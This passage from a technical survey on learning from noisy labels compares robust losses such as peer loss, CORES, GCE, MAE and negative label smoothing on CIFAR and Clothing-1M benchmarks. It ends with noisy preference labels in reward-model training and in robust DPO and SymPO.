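| CE | 85.5% | 76.2% | 59.8% | 57.8% | 41.2% | 25.7% |
| GCE | 85.8% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 57.0% | 39.8% | 24.9% |
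| DMI | 88.6% | 82.8% | 69.9% | 57.9% | 42.7% | 27.0% |
| Peer loss | 89.1% | 83.3% | 74.5% | 61.2% | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| CORES | 91.1% | 83.7% | 77.7% | 66.5% | 59.0% | 38.6% |
| Covariance correction | 92.0% | 85.0% | 79.8% | 69.1% | 63.2% | 43.6% |

DMI's lead over CE almost disappears on CIFAR-100, as expected when a 100-by-100 table is estimated from small batches. The covariance correction performs best throughout, but it also trains a second time using the proxy labels. The ablation does not include plain CE trained on those labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the covariances.

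These tests also go beyond what the CORES theorem covers. The noise recipe draws each picture's flip rate from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, then chooses the wrong class by a random projection of the pixels, which puts almost all the wrong-label probability on one class. The correct label is not the likeliest for about one picture in six at an average flip rate of 40%, and for most pictures at 60%.

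### Negative label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the label's weight of 1 with 1 − r and adds r/k to the weight of each of the k classes. It normally uses a small positive r to discourage overconfidence. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied negative values. With three classes and r = −0.3, the labelled class gets a weight of 1.2 and the others get −0.1 each, so lowering their probabilities also reduces the loss.

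Dividing this loss by 1 − r gives the CORES loss for equally common labels, with beta = −r/(1 − r). Beta is 0 for plain CE and 0.5 for r = −1, and it approaches 1 as r goes to minus infinity. Losses with negative smoothing therefore lie between CE and peer loss. Wei, Liu and colleagues prove the link to peer loss for the case of two recorded labels that are equally common.

The right value of beta for uniform noise follows from splitting CE into a symmetric part and a label-blind part. Noise multiplies the symmetric part by 1 − eta k/(k − 1), and smoothing multiplies the label-blind part by 1 − beta. If beta = eta k/(k − 1), both parts shrink equally and the result is clean CE on a smaller scale. With ten classes and 40% noise, this gives beta = 0.44 and r = −0.8. For two classes with equal flip rates, the loss with this beta is the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, which needs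 the noise rate.

In practice, the exact value, r = −0.8, was not the best. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for r = −6 and 80.4% for plain CE. Ordinary smoothing with r = 0.4 reached 81.5%, so part of the benefit does not depend on the sign of r.

Negative smoothing can also make training unstable. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) points out that the target can lie outside the range of softmax, and the loss then has no minimum. In one of Wei, Liu and colleagues' tests, the average loss fell to −61,893.

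### Results on human labels

Wei, Liu and colleagues also compared these losses on real label noise in Clothing-1M, where the labels come from the text that sellers wrote around their pictures. For both kinds of smoothing, the table gives the result at the best r.

| Loss | Clothing-1M | CIFAR-10N, majority vote | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 68.9% | 87.8% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
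| Peer loss | 72.6% | 90.8% | 82.5% | 57.6% |
| f-divergence | 73.1% | 91.6% | 82.5% | 57.1% |
| Label smoothing | 73.4% | 91.6% | 82.8% | 55.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 74.2% | 92.0% | 83.0% | 58.6% |

On Clothing-1M, other papers report 72.5% for DMI, 73.2% for CORES and 74.2% for the covariance correction. All of these papers report 68.94% for CE, so they probably copied the figure instead of training CE with their own recipe. CORES was also trained with blended pairs of images and with the recorded classes balanced in each epoch, which could account for some of its lead. Cheng and colleagues concede that Clothing-1M violates their second premise, because of confusion between "knitwear" and "sweater".

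There is little recent evidence on these methods. The 2026 comparison by Lemire Paquin and colleagues includes none of them. The closest loss it tests is the unhinged loss, which did worse than alpha-MAE on human labels. Scores from the 2026 comparison are not directly comparable with those in the table because the training recipes differ too much. On the worst set, CE alone scored 16 points higher in the 2026 comparison than in Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

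## What these losses assume in place of the noise rate

None of the losses covered so far takes the noise rate as an input. But noisy labels alone do not determine which classifier is most accurate, so each loss depends on some other assumption. Many also have a tuning constant whose best value depends on the noise.

### One data set, three best rules

In the two-group example, 40% of the recorded labels in group A and 30% in group B are positive. These shares came from true shares of 60% and 40%, with flip rates e+ = 0.4 and e- = 0.1. The same recorded shares would arise from true shares of 40% and 30% with no noise, or from true shares of 80% and 60% with e+ = 0.5 and e- = 0. The table gives each rule's error on the true labels in each case.

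| Rule | No noise | e+ = 0.4, e- = 0.1 | e+ = 0.5, e- = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative everywhere | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Positive in A, negative in B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Positive everywhere | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Each column has a different best rule, although the recorded data are identical. Minimising a loss computed from those data alone gives the same rule in all three columns, so that rule can be the best in only one of them. More data would not help, because the shares are already exact.

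The zero-one loss selects "negative everywhere", which is best if there is no noise. Peer loss selects "positive in A, negative in B", which is best in the middle column. If the labels are all correct, using peer loss raises the error rate from 0.35 to 0.45, but the rule it selects still has the lowest balanced error rate (BER) in all three cases.

Any e+ up to 0.6 combined with any e- up to 0.3 also fits these labels. Which classifier is most accurate depends only on e+ − e-. "Negative everywhere" is most accurate when this difference is below 0.2, "positive everywhere" when it is above 0.4, and "positive in A, negative in B" when it is in between.

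The noisy labels do show that group A has the larger true share of positives, as long as e+ + e- is below 1. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, prove the general version for two classes, that class-conditional noise does not change the order of inputs from least to most likely positive. The right cut-off remains unknown.

### What it takes to identify the noise

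*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the same problem for any number of classes. The probabilities of the recorded labels are the product of the transition matrix and the true class probabilities, and many pairs of matrix and class probabilities have the same product. A model can therefore match the recorded labels perfectly and still have the wrong class probabilities.

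For two classes, Blanchard and colleagues give two conditions that together leave only one solution. The first is that e+ + e- is below 1. The second, mutual irreducibility, is that neither class's input distribution is a mixture that includes the other's. Roughly, each class must have some inputs that almost never belong to the other class. The solution is the one with the most noise that the data allow.

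For the two groups, that solution has e+ = 0.6 and e- = 0.3, with everyone in A positive and everyone in B negative. It is unique, but it matches none of the three cases in the table, because in each case both groups contain both classes. Estimating the noise rate therefore also requires an assumption that we cannot confirm from the noisy labels. In *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, Scott (2015) proves how fast such estimates improve with more data, but only under a further assumption about the distribution. The 2026 method of de Juan and colleagues still assumes that each label is more common among examples of its own class than among those of any other class.

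The problem is harder if each input can have its own flip rates. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of an input whose recorded label is positive 70% of the time. The true label could be positive every time, with both flip rates at 0.3, or positive 70% of the time, with e+ = 0.1 and e- = 0.233.

They prove that if an input's transition matrix is invertible, three independent labels for that input are necessary and sufficient to recover the matrix, up to the names of the classes. With two classes, this follows from counting the three unknowns, which are the true share of positives, e+ and e-. One label per input gives one frequency, the share of labels that are positive. Two labels give two frequencies, how often both are positive and how often they disagree, and three labels give three.

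Even three labels per picture are too few to estimate these frequencies for that picture alone, so practical methods pool similar pictures. Some take the extra labels from a picture's two nearest neighbours and assume that all three pictures have the same true label and flip rates. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that the true labels match for more than 99% of examples when a network trained on clean labels measures similarity, but for only about 80% when the network was trained on noisy labels. They use their own result to argue that robust training does not remove the need to collect several labels per example.

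### The assumptions behind each loss

The table lists what each loss needs for its guarantee, and the rule it selects for the two groups.

| Loss | Assumption about the noise | Other assumption | Rule selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric loss | Uniform, below (k − 1)/k | None | Negative everywhere |
| Bounded symmetric loss | Correct label likeliest at every input | Some classifier has zero clean risk | Negative everywhere |
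| Asymmetric loss | Correct label likeliest by a large enough margin | Classes do not overlap, and the model can fit every input | Negative everywhere |
| GCE | As for symmetric losses | As for symmetric losses, with a weaker guarantee | Negative everywhere |
| Peer loss, alpha = 1 | Class-conditional, e+ + e- below 1 | True classes equal in size, or BER is the goal | Positive in A only |
| Symmetric loss, equal weight for each recorded class | Class-conditional, e+ + e- below 1 | BER is the goal | Positive in A only |
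| CORES | Correct label likeliest at every input | Classes do not overlap, and beta is within its limits | Depends on beta |

Which assumption is reasonable depends on the task. Zero clean risk is a fair approximation when classifying sharp pictures of trucks and horses, but a poor one when predicting which patients will return to hospital, because patients with the same records can have different outcomes.

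Changing the goal to BER or AUC avoids any assumption about class sizes or overlap, but few other measures allow this. Menon and colleagues list the F-score, a common measure for rare classes, among those that need the noise rates. Blanchard and colleagues show that enforcing a limit on false positives also requires them. Suppose a rule flags 5% of truly negative examples and 80% of truly positive ones, and 20% of the examples labelled negative are truly positive. The rule then flags 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20% of the examples labelled negative, so a rule that meets a 5% limit appears to far exceed it.

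### Tuning constants that stand in for the noise rate

The exact weight alpha for peer loss is 0, 1 and 1.67 in the three cases in the first table, so choosing alpha amounts to choosing between noise rates that fit the data equally well. Other losses have constants that work similarly.

| Loss | Constant | How the best value depends on the noise | How it was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCE | q | Noisier labels need a larger q to prevent overfitting | 0.7 in all main comparisons |
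| Truncated GCE | Threshold | Depends on the noise in the labels | 0.5 throughout |
| Peer loss | alpha | Depends on e+ − e- | 1 for balanced classes, otherwise by noisy validation |
| CORES | beta | Both limits depend on the flip rates | 2 for ten classes, 20 for 100 |
| MAE with rescaled weights | t | 2.0 for clean CIFAR-100, 3.0 at 60% uniform noise | Tuned for each kind and level of noise |

The threshold in truncated GCE has the most direct link to the noise rate. Zhang and Sabuncu write that training would ideally use all the correctly labelled examples and ignore the rest. The share of examples kept would then equal 1 minus the noise rate.

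Zhang and Sabuncu tested truncated GCE with a fixed threshold on Fashion-MNIST. With 10% class-conditional flips, it reached 93.5% accuracy, slightly below CE at 94.1%. With 40% flips, it reached 91.6%, against 89.8% for CE. Whether to use truncated GCE therefore depends on how noisy the labels are. They expected better results from tuning q and the threshold.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned their constants at one noise level and reused them at the others. This is fairer than using knowledge of the noise to tune them separately at each level. However, few real data sets have 80% wrong labels, so constants tuned at that level may not suit most people's data.

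### Choosing constants on noisy validation data

The usual alternative is to hold out some of the noisy data and choose the constant that gives the highest accuracy on its labels. Under uniform noise, this ranks models correctly on average, because the noise only shrinks the differences in accuracy. But with ten classes and 80% noise, a 2-point difference in clean accuracy shrinks to 0.22 points. If 5,000 pictures are held out and the clean accuracy is about 65%, the standard error of each noisy accuracy is about 0.5 points, so the choice could easily be due to chance.

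With two classes, class-conditional noise multiplies the clean error by 1 − e+ − e- and, apart from a constant, adds (e+ − e-) times the share predicted positive, as the derivation of alpha showed. Noisy accuracy therefore ranks models correctly if the flip rates are equal or the models predict positive equally often, but otherwise it can rank them wrongly. Suppose e+ = 0.4 and e- = 0.1, and one model's clean error is 2 points lower than another's but it predicts positive 5 points more often. Its noisy error is higher by 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 5 = 0.5 points, so validation on noisy labels would reject the better model.

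With more classes, noisy validation gives too little weight to the mistakes that the noise makes more likely. If 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile", calling a truck an automobile lowers the expected accuracy on that truck by only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 1 for a mistake on a class whose labels are all correct.

Validation on noisy labels cannot find the right alpha for peer loss, even with unlimited data. With the zero-one loss, alpha = 0 minimises the noisy error, so no other value can score better on noisy accuracy. If the criterion is the balanced error rate on noisy labels, alpha = 1 always scores best. The choice of criterion therefore determines alpha, whatever the true flip rates are. Validation may still help in practice by detecting overfitting, which could explain part of the good results that Liu and Guo got from tuning alpha this way.

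### Learning the constants from clean data

A few clean labels can resolve an ambiguity that would remain with any number of noisy labels. In the two-group example, the true share of positives in group A could be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. A hundred clean labels from that group would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05, small enough to tell these values apart.

Ding, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness*, use clean labels to learn the constants of a robust loss, and let them vary between examples. A small second network, the adjuster, takes the score of an example's label minus the highest score of any other class. From this it computes the constants for that example, such as q in GCE. Training repeats three steps:

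1. Take a trial step with the classifier on a batch of noisy examples, using the adjuster's current constants.
2. Measure the resulting classifier's CE on a batch of clean examples, and change the adjuster to reduce it.
3. Take the real step with the classifier, using the updated constants.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Ding and colleagues used 1,000 clean images for this. They also tuned the constants of the ordinary robust losses on these images, an advantage most users of those losses don't have. Meta-Weight-Net uses the clean images too, but it learns a weight for each example's cross-entropy instead of the constants of a robust loss. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the last five epochs.

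| Data and noise | CE | GCE, tuned q | GCE, learned q | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 93.1% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 78.9% | 83.2% | 83.4% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-conditional | 82.2% | 83.1% | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% input-dependent | 55.0% | 57.4% | 64.2% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 44.0% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-conditional | 59.5% | 60.1% | 62.1% | 60.7% |
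| CIFAR-100, 40% input-dependent | 39.0% | 38.7% | 39.7% | 40.1% |

On CIFAR-10, a single well-chosen q does almost as well as a learned one under uniform noise, but learning q helps more when the noise varies between classes or inputs. Meta-Weight-Net gets similar gains without a robust loss, and does much better in one row, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the clean labels. With 60% class-conditional flips on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues report a lead of more than 20 points over the ordinary robust losses. At that noise rate, most labels in the affected classes are wrong, so the noisy labels alone favour the wrong class.

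Their theory does little to explain the gains. It covers a version of GCE that acts as CE when the label is the class the network predicts and as MAE otherwise. The sum of this loss over all labels can vary by log k + 1/k − 1, which is 1.40 for ten classes. For ordinary GCE, the sum can vary by 1.42 at q = 0.7 and 0.73 at q = 0.8, so raising q alone gives a stronger guarantee.

If the 1,000 pictures with clean labels also have recorded labels, one can measure the noise rate directly by counting how often the two disagree. For a class with a 40% flip rate, the standard error is about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, with about 100 of these pictures per class, and about 15 on CIFAR-100, with about ten per class. Ding and colleagues mention methods that estimate the transition matrix from clean data but leave them out of their main comparison, so that comparison does not show whether learning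 the constants works better than estimating the noise.

A trained adjuster can also set the constants for a new data set without any clean labels from it. Ding and colleagues tried this on Tiny-ImageNet and on two data sets with real label noise, ANIMAL-10N and Food-101N, and report better accuracy than with conventional tuning. Reusing the adjuster instead assumes that scores and wrong labels are related in a similar way in the old and new data.

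## What the guarantees say about trained neural networks

The theorems for symmetric losses describe the classifier with the lowest expected loss over the whole population. Applying them to trained neural networks raises two objections. First, a flexible model with unlimited data does not need a robust loss, because CE then picks the right classes too. Second, a network trained on finite data can memorise every label, right or wrong, and doing so minimises the training loss under CE, GCE and MAE alike.

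### Cross-entropy with unlimited data

Under uniform noise, the probability that an input's recorded label is i equals

(1 − eta k/(k − 1)) × (the probability that its true label is i) + eta/(k − 1).

As long as eta is below (k − 1)/k, the probability that a class is the recorded label rises with the probability that it is the true one, so the most likely true class is also the most likely recorded class. The minimiser of CE outputs the probabilities of the recorded labels, so it predicts the right class. In the earlier example with ten classes and 40% noise, it gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and every other class 0.044.

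In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten apply the formula at each input separately, so the noise rate can vary between inputs and the classes can overlap. They conclude that theory gives no reason to prefer an arbitrary robust loss to CE under this kind of noise. Neither kind of loss guarantees reliable probabilities, for the reasons given earlier.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turn this into a theorem about deep networks. They compare a network with the Bayes rule, which predicts the likeliest true class at every input and has the lowest possible error rate. The proof has three steps:

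1. Some networks are consistent. As the data grow, the average gap between their outputs and the probabilities of the recorded labels shrinks to zero.
2. Uniform noise below (k − 1)/k keeps the classes in the same order at every input.
3. Choosing the class with the largest output therefore gives an error rate that approaches that of the Bayes rule.

The first step relies on earlier results. They cover certain fully connected and convolutional networks with fewer parameters than training examples, and some with more, provided that the initial weights, step size and number of steps are suitable. The theorem does not cover every network trained until it fits all its labels.

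For two classes with unequal flip rates below one half, Priebe and colleagues quote an older result that the error rate approaches the Bayes error times

1 + 2|e+ − e-| / (1 − 2 max(e+, e-)).

This is only an upper bound. In the two-group example, where e+ = 0.4, e- = 0.1 and the Bayes error is 0.40, it gives 1.6, while the actual error rate is 0.50. But it implies that unequal flip rates do no harm in the limit when the Bayes error is zero, a condition similar to the zero-risk premise for symmetric losses.

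### How much better could any method do?

In *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study how well any method can learn from noisy labels alone. Their answer depends on the relative signal strength, which measures how clearly the recorded labels favour the right class at a given input. For each class j, the most likely recorded label's lead in probability over j is divided by the most likely true label's lead over j. The relative signal strength is the smallest of these ratios, ignoring any class for which both leads are zero.

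Under uniform noise, the signal strength is 1 − eta k/(k − 1) wherever a single true class is most likely. Noise shrinks the risk of a symmetric loss by the same factor. For the blurred cat, labelled "cat" with probability 0.55 and "dog" with probability 0.43, the signal strength is 0.12. The signal strength is zero wherever the most likely recorded label is a wrong class.

Now suppose that the signal strength exceeds some number s on all but a share r of the inputs. The method under study is to ignore the noise and choose the classifier that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. Wherever the signal is stronger than s, a prediction's excess error on true labels is at most its excess error on recorded labels divided by s. Elsewhere the excess error is at most 1. Adding the two parts, the classifier's expected error rate exceeds the Bayes error by at most about

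r + (1/s) × √(V/n),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here n is the number of examples and V measures the flexibility of the set of classifiers.

The paper also proves a lower bound. For any method, there is a problem with the same r and s on which the expected excess error is at least r(k − 1)/k plus a term proportional to (1/s) × √(1/n). The two bounds nearly match, so in the worst case no method can do much better than one that ignores the noise. With ten classes and uniform noise, r can be zero. Keeping the second term fixed still takes about 3 times as much data at 40% noise as with clean labels, and 81 times as much at 80%.

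Peer loss beats the noise-ignorant rule in the two-group example because it assumes that the true classes are equally common. It can do worse than that rule when the assumption is false. The worst-case lower bound rules out a method that beats the noise-ignorant rule on every problem without such knowledge, but it doesn't rule out one that does better when its user knows something about the noise.

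The upper bound also has premises that limit what it says about CE:

- The classifier minimises the zero-one loss, which is itself symmetric and infeasible to minimise directly.
- The set of classifiers must include the one that predicts the likeliest recorded label at every input.
- V must be much smaller than n. If a network can fit any labelling of its training set, V is at least n and the bound is useless.

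Ghosh and colleagues' finite-sample theorem for symmetric losses has a similar limitation. It assumes a fixed set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. For a large network, the VC dimension can far exceed the number of training examples.

### Ignoring the noise in practice

*Ignorance Is Bliss* first tests noise-ignorant training on MNIST with a small convolutional network. After ten epochs, average test accuracy was 99.0% with clean labels, 97.4% at 60% uniform noise and 84.9% at 85%. It fell to 9.1% at 90%, where the labels carry no information. Ghosh and colleagues had reported only 58.9% for CE on MNIST at 60% noise. The two experiments used different networks and training recipes, but the gap shows that calling a loss fragile is misleading without describing how the network was trained.

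For harder images, the paper acknowledges that a large network trained this way overfits. It recommends a different procedure:

1. Turn each picture into a list of features, using a network that has never seen the noisy labels.
2. Fit a linear classifier to those features and the noisy labels with ordinary logistic regression, choosing its settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels.

The best features came from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. The table compares this procedure with DivideMix and with ProMix, which previously had the best results on these data sets.

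| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority vote | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 95.0% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| ProMix | 97.7% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| Linear, DINOv2 features | 98.7% | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Linear, ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet | 89.2% | 85.3% | 62.9% |
| Linear, ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels | 91.8% | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| Linear, raw pixels | 40.7% | 38.4% | 16.6% |

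The record scores are due more to DINOv2 than to how the classifier handles noise. With either ResNet-50, the same procedure falls well short of DivideMix. But the procedure's robustness to noise does not depend on the quality of the features. On raw pixels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 41.4% with clean labels to 40.5% at 40% uniform noise.

The noisiest label set in CIFAR-10N has 40% wrong labels, but the paper estimates that the most likely label is wrong for at most about 4% of images. That would explain why ignoring the noise works so well there. The estimate compares two linear classifiers on DINOv2 features, one trained on clean labels and one on noisy labels, so it depends on how accurate their predicted probabilities are. On CIFAR-10 with added input-dependent noise, accuracy with DINOv2 features was still 98.2% with 30% wrong labels but fell to 74.7% with 50%.

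### Memorising minimises every loss

Unlike the linear classifier, a full network can memorise many wrong labels. *Ignorance Is Bliss* also fitted the linear classifier first and then trained the whole network on the same labels. Each cell gives test accuracy before and after that second stage.

| Features | CIFAR-10, clean labels | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small version | 96.1% → 98.2% | 91.1% → 67.4% | 72.5% → 64.8% |
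| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 90.2% → 95.9% | 85.3% → 71.9% | 62.9% → 63.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 without labels | 92.5% → 94.1% | 87.9% → 65.0% | 58.0% → 54.5% |

Training the whole network helps with clean labels but costs 13 to 24 points on the worst set.

A robust loss does not, in principle, prevent a network from memorising wrong labels. CE, GCE and MAE are all zero when the network gives the recorded label a probability of 1. If a network can do this for every training example, then memorising every label, including the wrong ones, minimises all three losses on the training set.

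This doesn't contradict the theorem for symmetric losses, which concerns labels that the network has not seen. For an example with ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the table gives the average loss under 1 − p_y of two fully confident networks on the training pictures.

| Network | Recorded training labels | Fresh noisy labels for the same pictures | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts every true class | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
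| Has memorised every recorded label | 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

By the theorem, the loss on fresh noisy labels ranks the two networks correctly. Training instead measures the loss on the recorded labels, which is lower for the memorising network. With a fixed set of classifiers and enough data, the values in the first two columns would be close for every classifier in the set, but modern networks are usually too flexible for that.

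Patel and Sastry (2021), in *Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, reply that symmetric losses do resist memorisation. They trained the same networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with 20%, 40% and 60% uniform noise, changing only the loss. Their symmetric loss was the robust log loss:

−log(a + p_y) + the average of log(a + p_i) over the other classes + a constant.

With cross-entropy, the networks fitted nearly all the recorded labels at every noise level. Early in training, their predictions agreed more often with the original labels than with the corrupted ones, but this later reversed. That reversal never happened with the robust log loss. At 20% and 40% noise, the share of recorded labels that the network fitted fell by roughly the noise rate, as one would expect if it ignored the wrong ones.

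These experiments are good evidence that the loss changes what a network learns within 100 or 200 epochs. Patel and Sastry's explanation is weaker. They infer from the theorem for uniform noise that every local minimum of the noisy risk is also a local minimum of the clean risk, and they expect something similar to hold on a finite training set. They do not prove that it does, and the memorising network shows that it can fail.

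Olmin and Lindsten tested whether MAE itself prevents memorisation by training a network with one hidden layer on MNIST with 30% and 50% uniform noise. When training started from random weights, MAE kept test accuracy high, while CE fitted almost every label within 500 epochs and lost test accuracy. They then trained with MAE from the weights reached with CE. The network remained overfitted, but its MAE training loss was lower than that of the network trained with MAE from random weights, which therefore had not reached the minimum of the MAE loss.

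Olmin and Lindsten conclude that training with MAE gets stuck in local minima. It may instead be moving very slowly, because MAE has almost no gradient on labels to which the model assigns a very low probability p_y. In either case, the protection against label noise comes from where training starts and how it proceeds, not from the location of the minimum.

### The path of training

A network learns correctly labelled examples first, and MAE and GCE then give mislabelled examples a small sample weight. Learning the correctly labelled examples also shifts the network's predictions for mislabelled pictures towards their true classes, which further lowers the probability of their recorded labels.

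Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove that stopping gradient descent early can protect a network from label noise without a robust loss. In Priebe and colleagues' summary, a network with one hidden layer trained this way fits the correct labels and essentially ignores the wrong ones. The proof assumes that small changes to the parameters can easily move the network's outputs in only a few directions. With k classes, it covers noise rates up to 1/(4(k − 1)), which is 25% for two classes but only 2.8% for ten, far below what networks tolerate in experiments.

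The advantage of a small weight on wrong labels fades once the network has learned the correctly labelled examples, because their weights then shrink too. The table shows the share of the total sample weight that comes from wrong labels when 40% of labels are wrong, assuming that every wrong label has a p_y of 0.001.

| p_y of correct labels | CE | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 87% | 5% | 0.7% |
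| 0.99 | 99% | 35% | 6% |
| 0.999 | Over 99% | 84% | 40% |
| 0.9999 | Over 99% | 98% | 87% |

A robust loss delays the stage at which wrong labels dominate. By then the total weight under MAE is tiny, so fitting those labels takes many steps, but a long enough training run can still fit them.

Ou and Zhang tested this prediction on MNIST with uniform noise by changing only the training schedule. Their usual recipe lowers the learning rate towards zero over 50 epochs. When they kept it constant and trained for much longer, the network eventually overfitted the wrong labels under MAE, as it did under CE. Either raising or lowering the constant rate could make CE look robust. A lower rate slows training, so the network does not finish learning the correct examples and those examples' weights stay large. Ou and Zhang attribute the effect of a higher rate to regularisation from larger, noisier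 steps.

In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, keeping the learning rate constant for most of a 200-epoch run improved almost every result with noisy labels, so a constant rate is not harmful in itself. The effect depends on whether the size and number of the steps let the network fit individual labels. On MNIST, the correct examples lose their weight early because the data set is easy, and this could take a very different amount of time on harder data.

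Overfitting also affects robust losses under ordinary training schedules on harder images. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* tracks test accuracy on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100N for GCE and for normalised CE combined with AUL. Accuracy rises quickly with both, then levels off or declines in several of the five noise settings. The declines are stronger evidence of overfitting than the levelling off, which could also mean that the network has learned all it can.

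Hu and Ma suspect that a network fitting wrong labels learns features that several wrong classes share. If some pictures of one class carry the label "3" and others "4", learning to output 3 may also raise the probability of 4. This is why their loss includes binary reduction. They do not measure the shared features directly.

### When the choice of loss should matter

A robust loss has the clearest theoretical advantage when the model is too limited to match the label frequencies. Minimising CE can then produce a worse classifier even with unlimited data, as in Long and Servedio's four-example problem. But this doesn't happen with every limited model, as the linear classifier on raw pixels shows.

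The practical case for noise-robust losses is strongest when a large network starts from random weights and trains for many epochs without a reliable way to choose the stopping point. Under 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-100, Hu and Ma got 57.5% accuracy with GCE and 40.0% with CE. Part of this advantage should disappear if the user can stop early or choose a learning rate that prevents memorisation.

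With good pretrained features and a linear classifier, the loss makes little difference. *Ignorance Is Bliss* compared three losses on DINOv2 features:

| Loss | CIFAR-10N, majority vote | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 98.7% | 95.7% | 92.9% | 83.2% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 95.6% | 90.7% | 82.6% |
| Sigmoid | 98.9% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 82.0% |

The largest difference between losses on noisy labels is 1.1 points, and CE is ahead on CIFAR-100N. MAE also learns 100 classes here, although it usually fails to when training starts from random weights. Pretraining does not have the same effect if the user then trains the whole network, because the network can again memorise noisy labels. A robust loss might help then, but the experiments with full training did not compare losses.

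The type of noise matters as well. With 40% class-conditional noise on CIFAR-100, Hu and Ma got 41.9% from GCE and 41.8% from CE. Priebe and colleagues conjecture that, for non-uniform noise, methods that estimate the structure of the noise from the noisy data will beat those that ignore it. The results of forward correction with the true noise matrix support this, but the matrix is hard to estimate well.

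## Noisy preference labels and demonstrations in language-model training

Language models are also trained on some wrong labels, both in people's comparisons of the models' answers and in the written demonstrations the models learn to imitate.

### Choosing between two answers is classification

An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. A reward model gives each answer a score. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the first answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the first score minus the second. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded choice. This is binary classification with the logistic loss, where the input is a pair of answers and the label is +1 if the first is marked better and −1 otherwise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the language model to produce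 high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It minimises the same logistic loss, but defines an answer's reward as a constant, beta, times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model.

*RE-PO* attributes wrong preference labels to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise, and careless or hostile feedback. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that flipping 10% more of the labels can reduce a model's win rate by 30%.

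### Robust DPO needs the flip rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every preference flips with the same known probability eta. Their loss is

[(1 − eta) L(recorded choice) − eta L(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2 eta),

which is the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues with equal flip rates. It adds eta/(1 − 2 eta) to the weight that DPO gives each pair. At eta = 0.4 this adds 2 to a weight between 0 and 1, so all pairs have similar influence, much as under the unhinged loss. An older variant, conservative DPO, has a plus sign in place of the minus and is ordinary label smoothing. Robust DPO is therefore negative label smoothing, and its loss on a single recorded choice likewise has no minimum.

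Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for models whose scores are linear in fixed features, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2 eta)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels, where eta is the noise rate. That is 25 times as many at 40% noise.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the preferences flipped. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. DPO with clean labels also scored 0.99. A second experiment used Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. The true flip rate was unknown, so they tried four values and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO, but DPO had no constant tuned on the test set.

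### Swapping the answers evens out the flip rates

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logistic loss with a symmetric one. Its method, SymPO, uses the sigmoid or ramp loss and does not need the flip rate. The sigmoid loss is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the recorded choice, so SymPO with this loss relates to DPO as MAE relates to CE.

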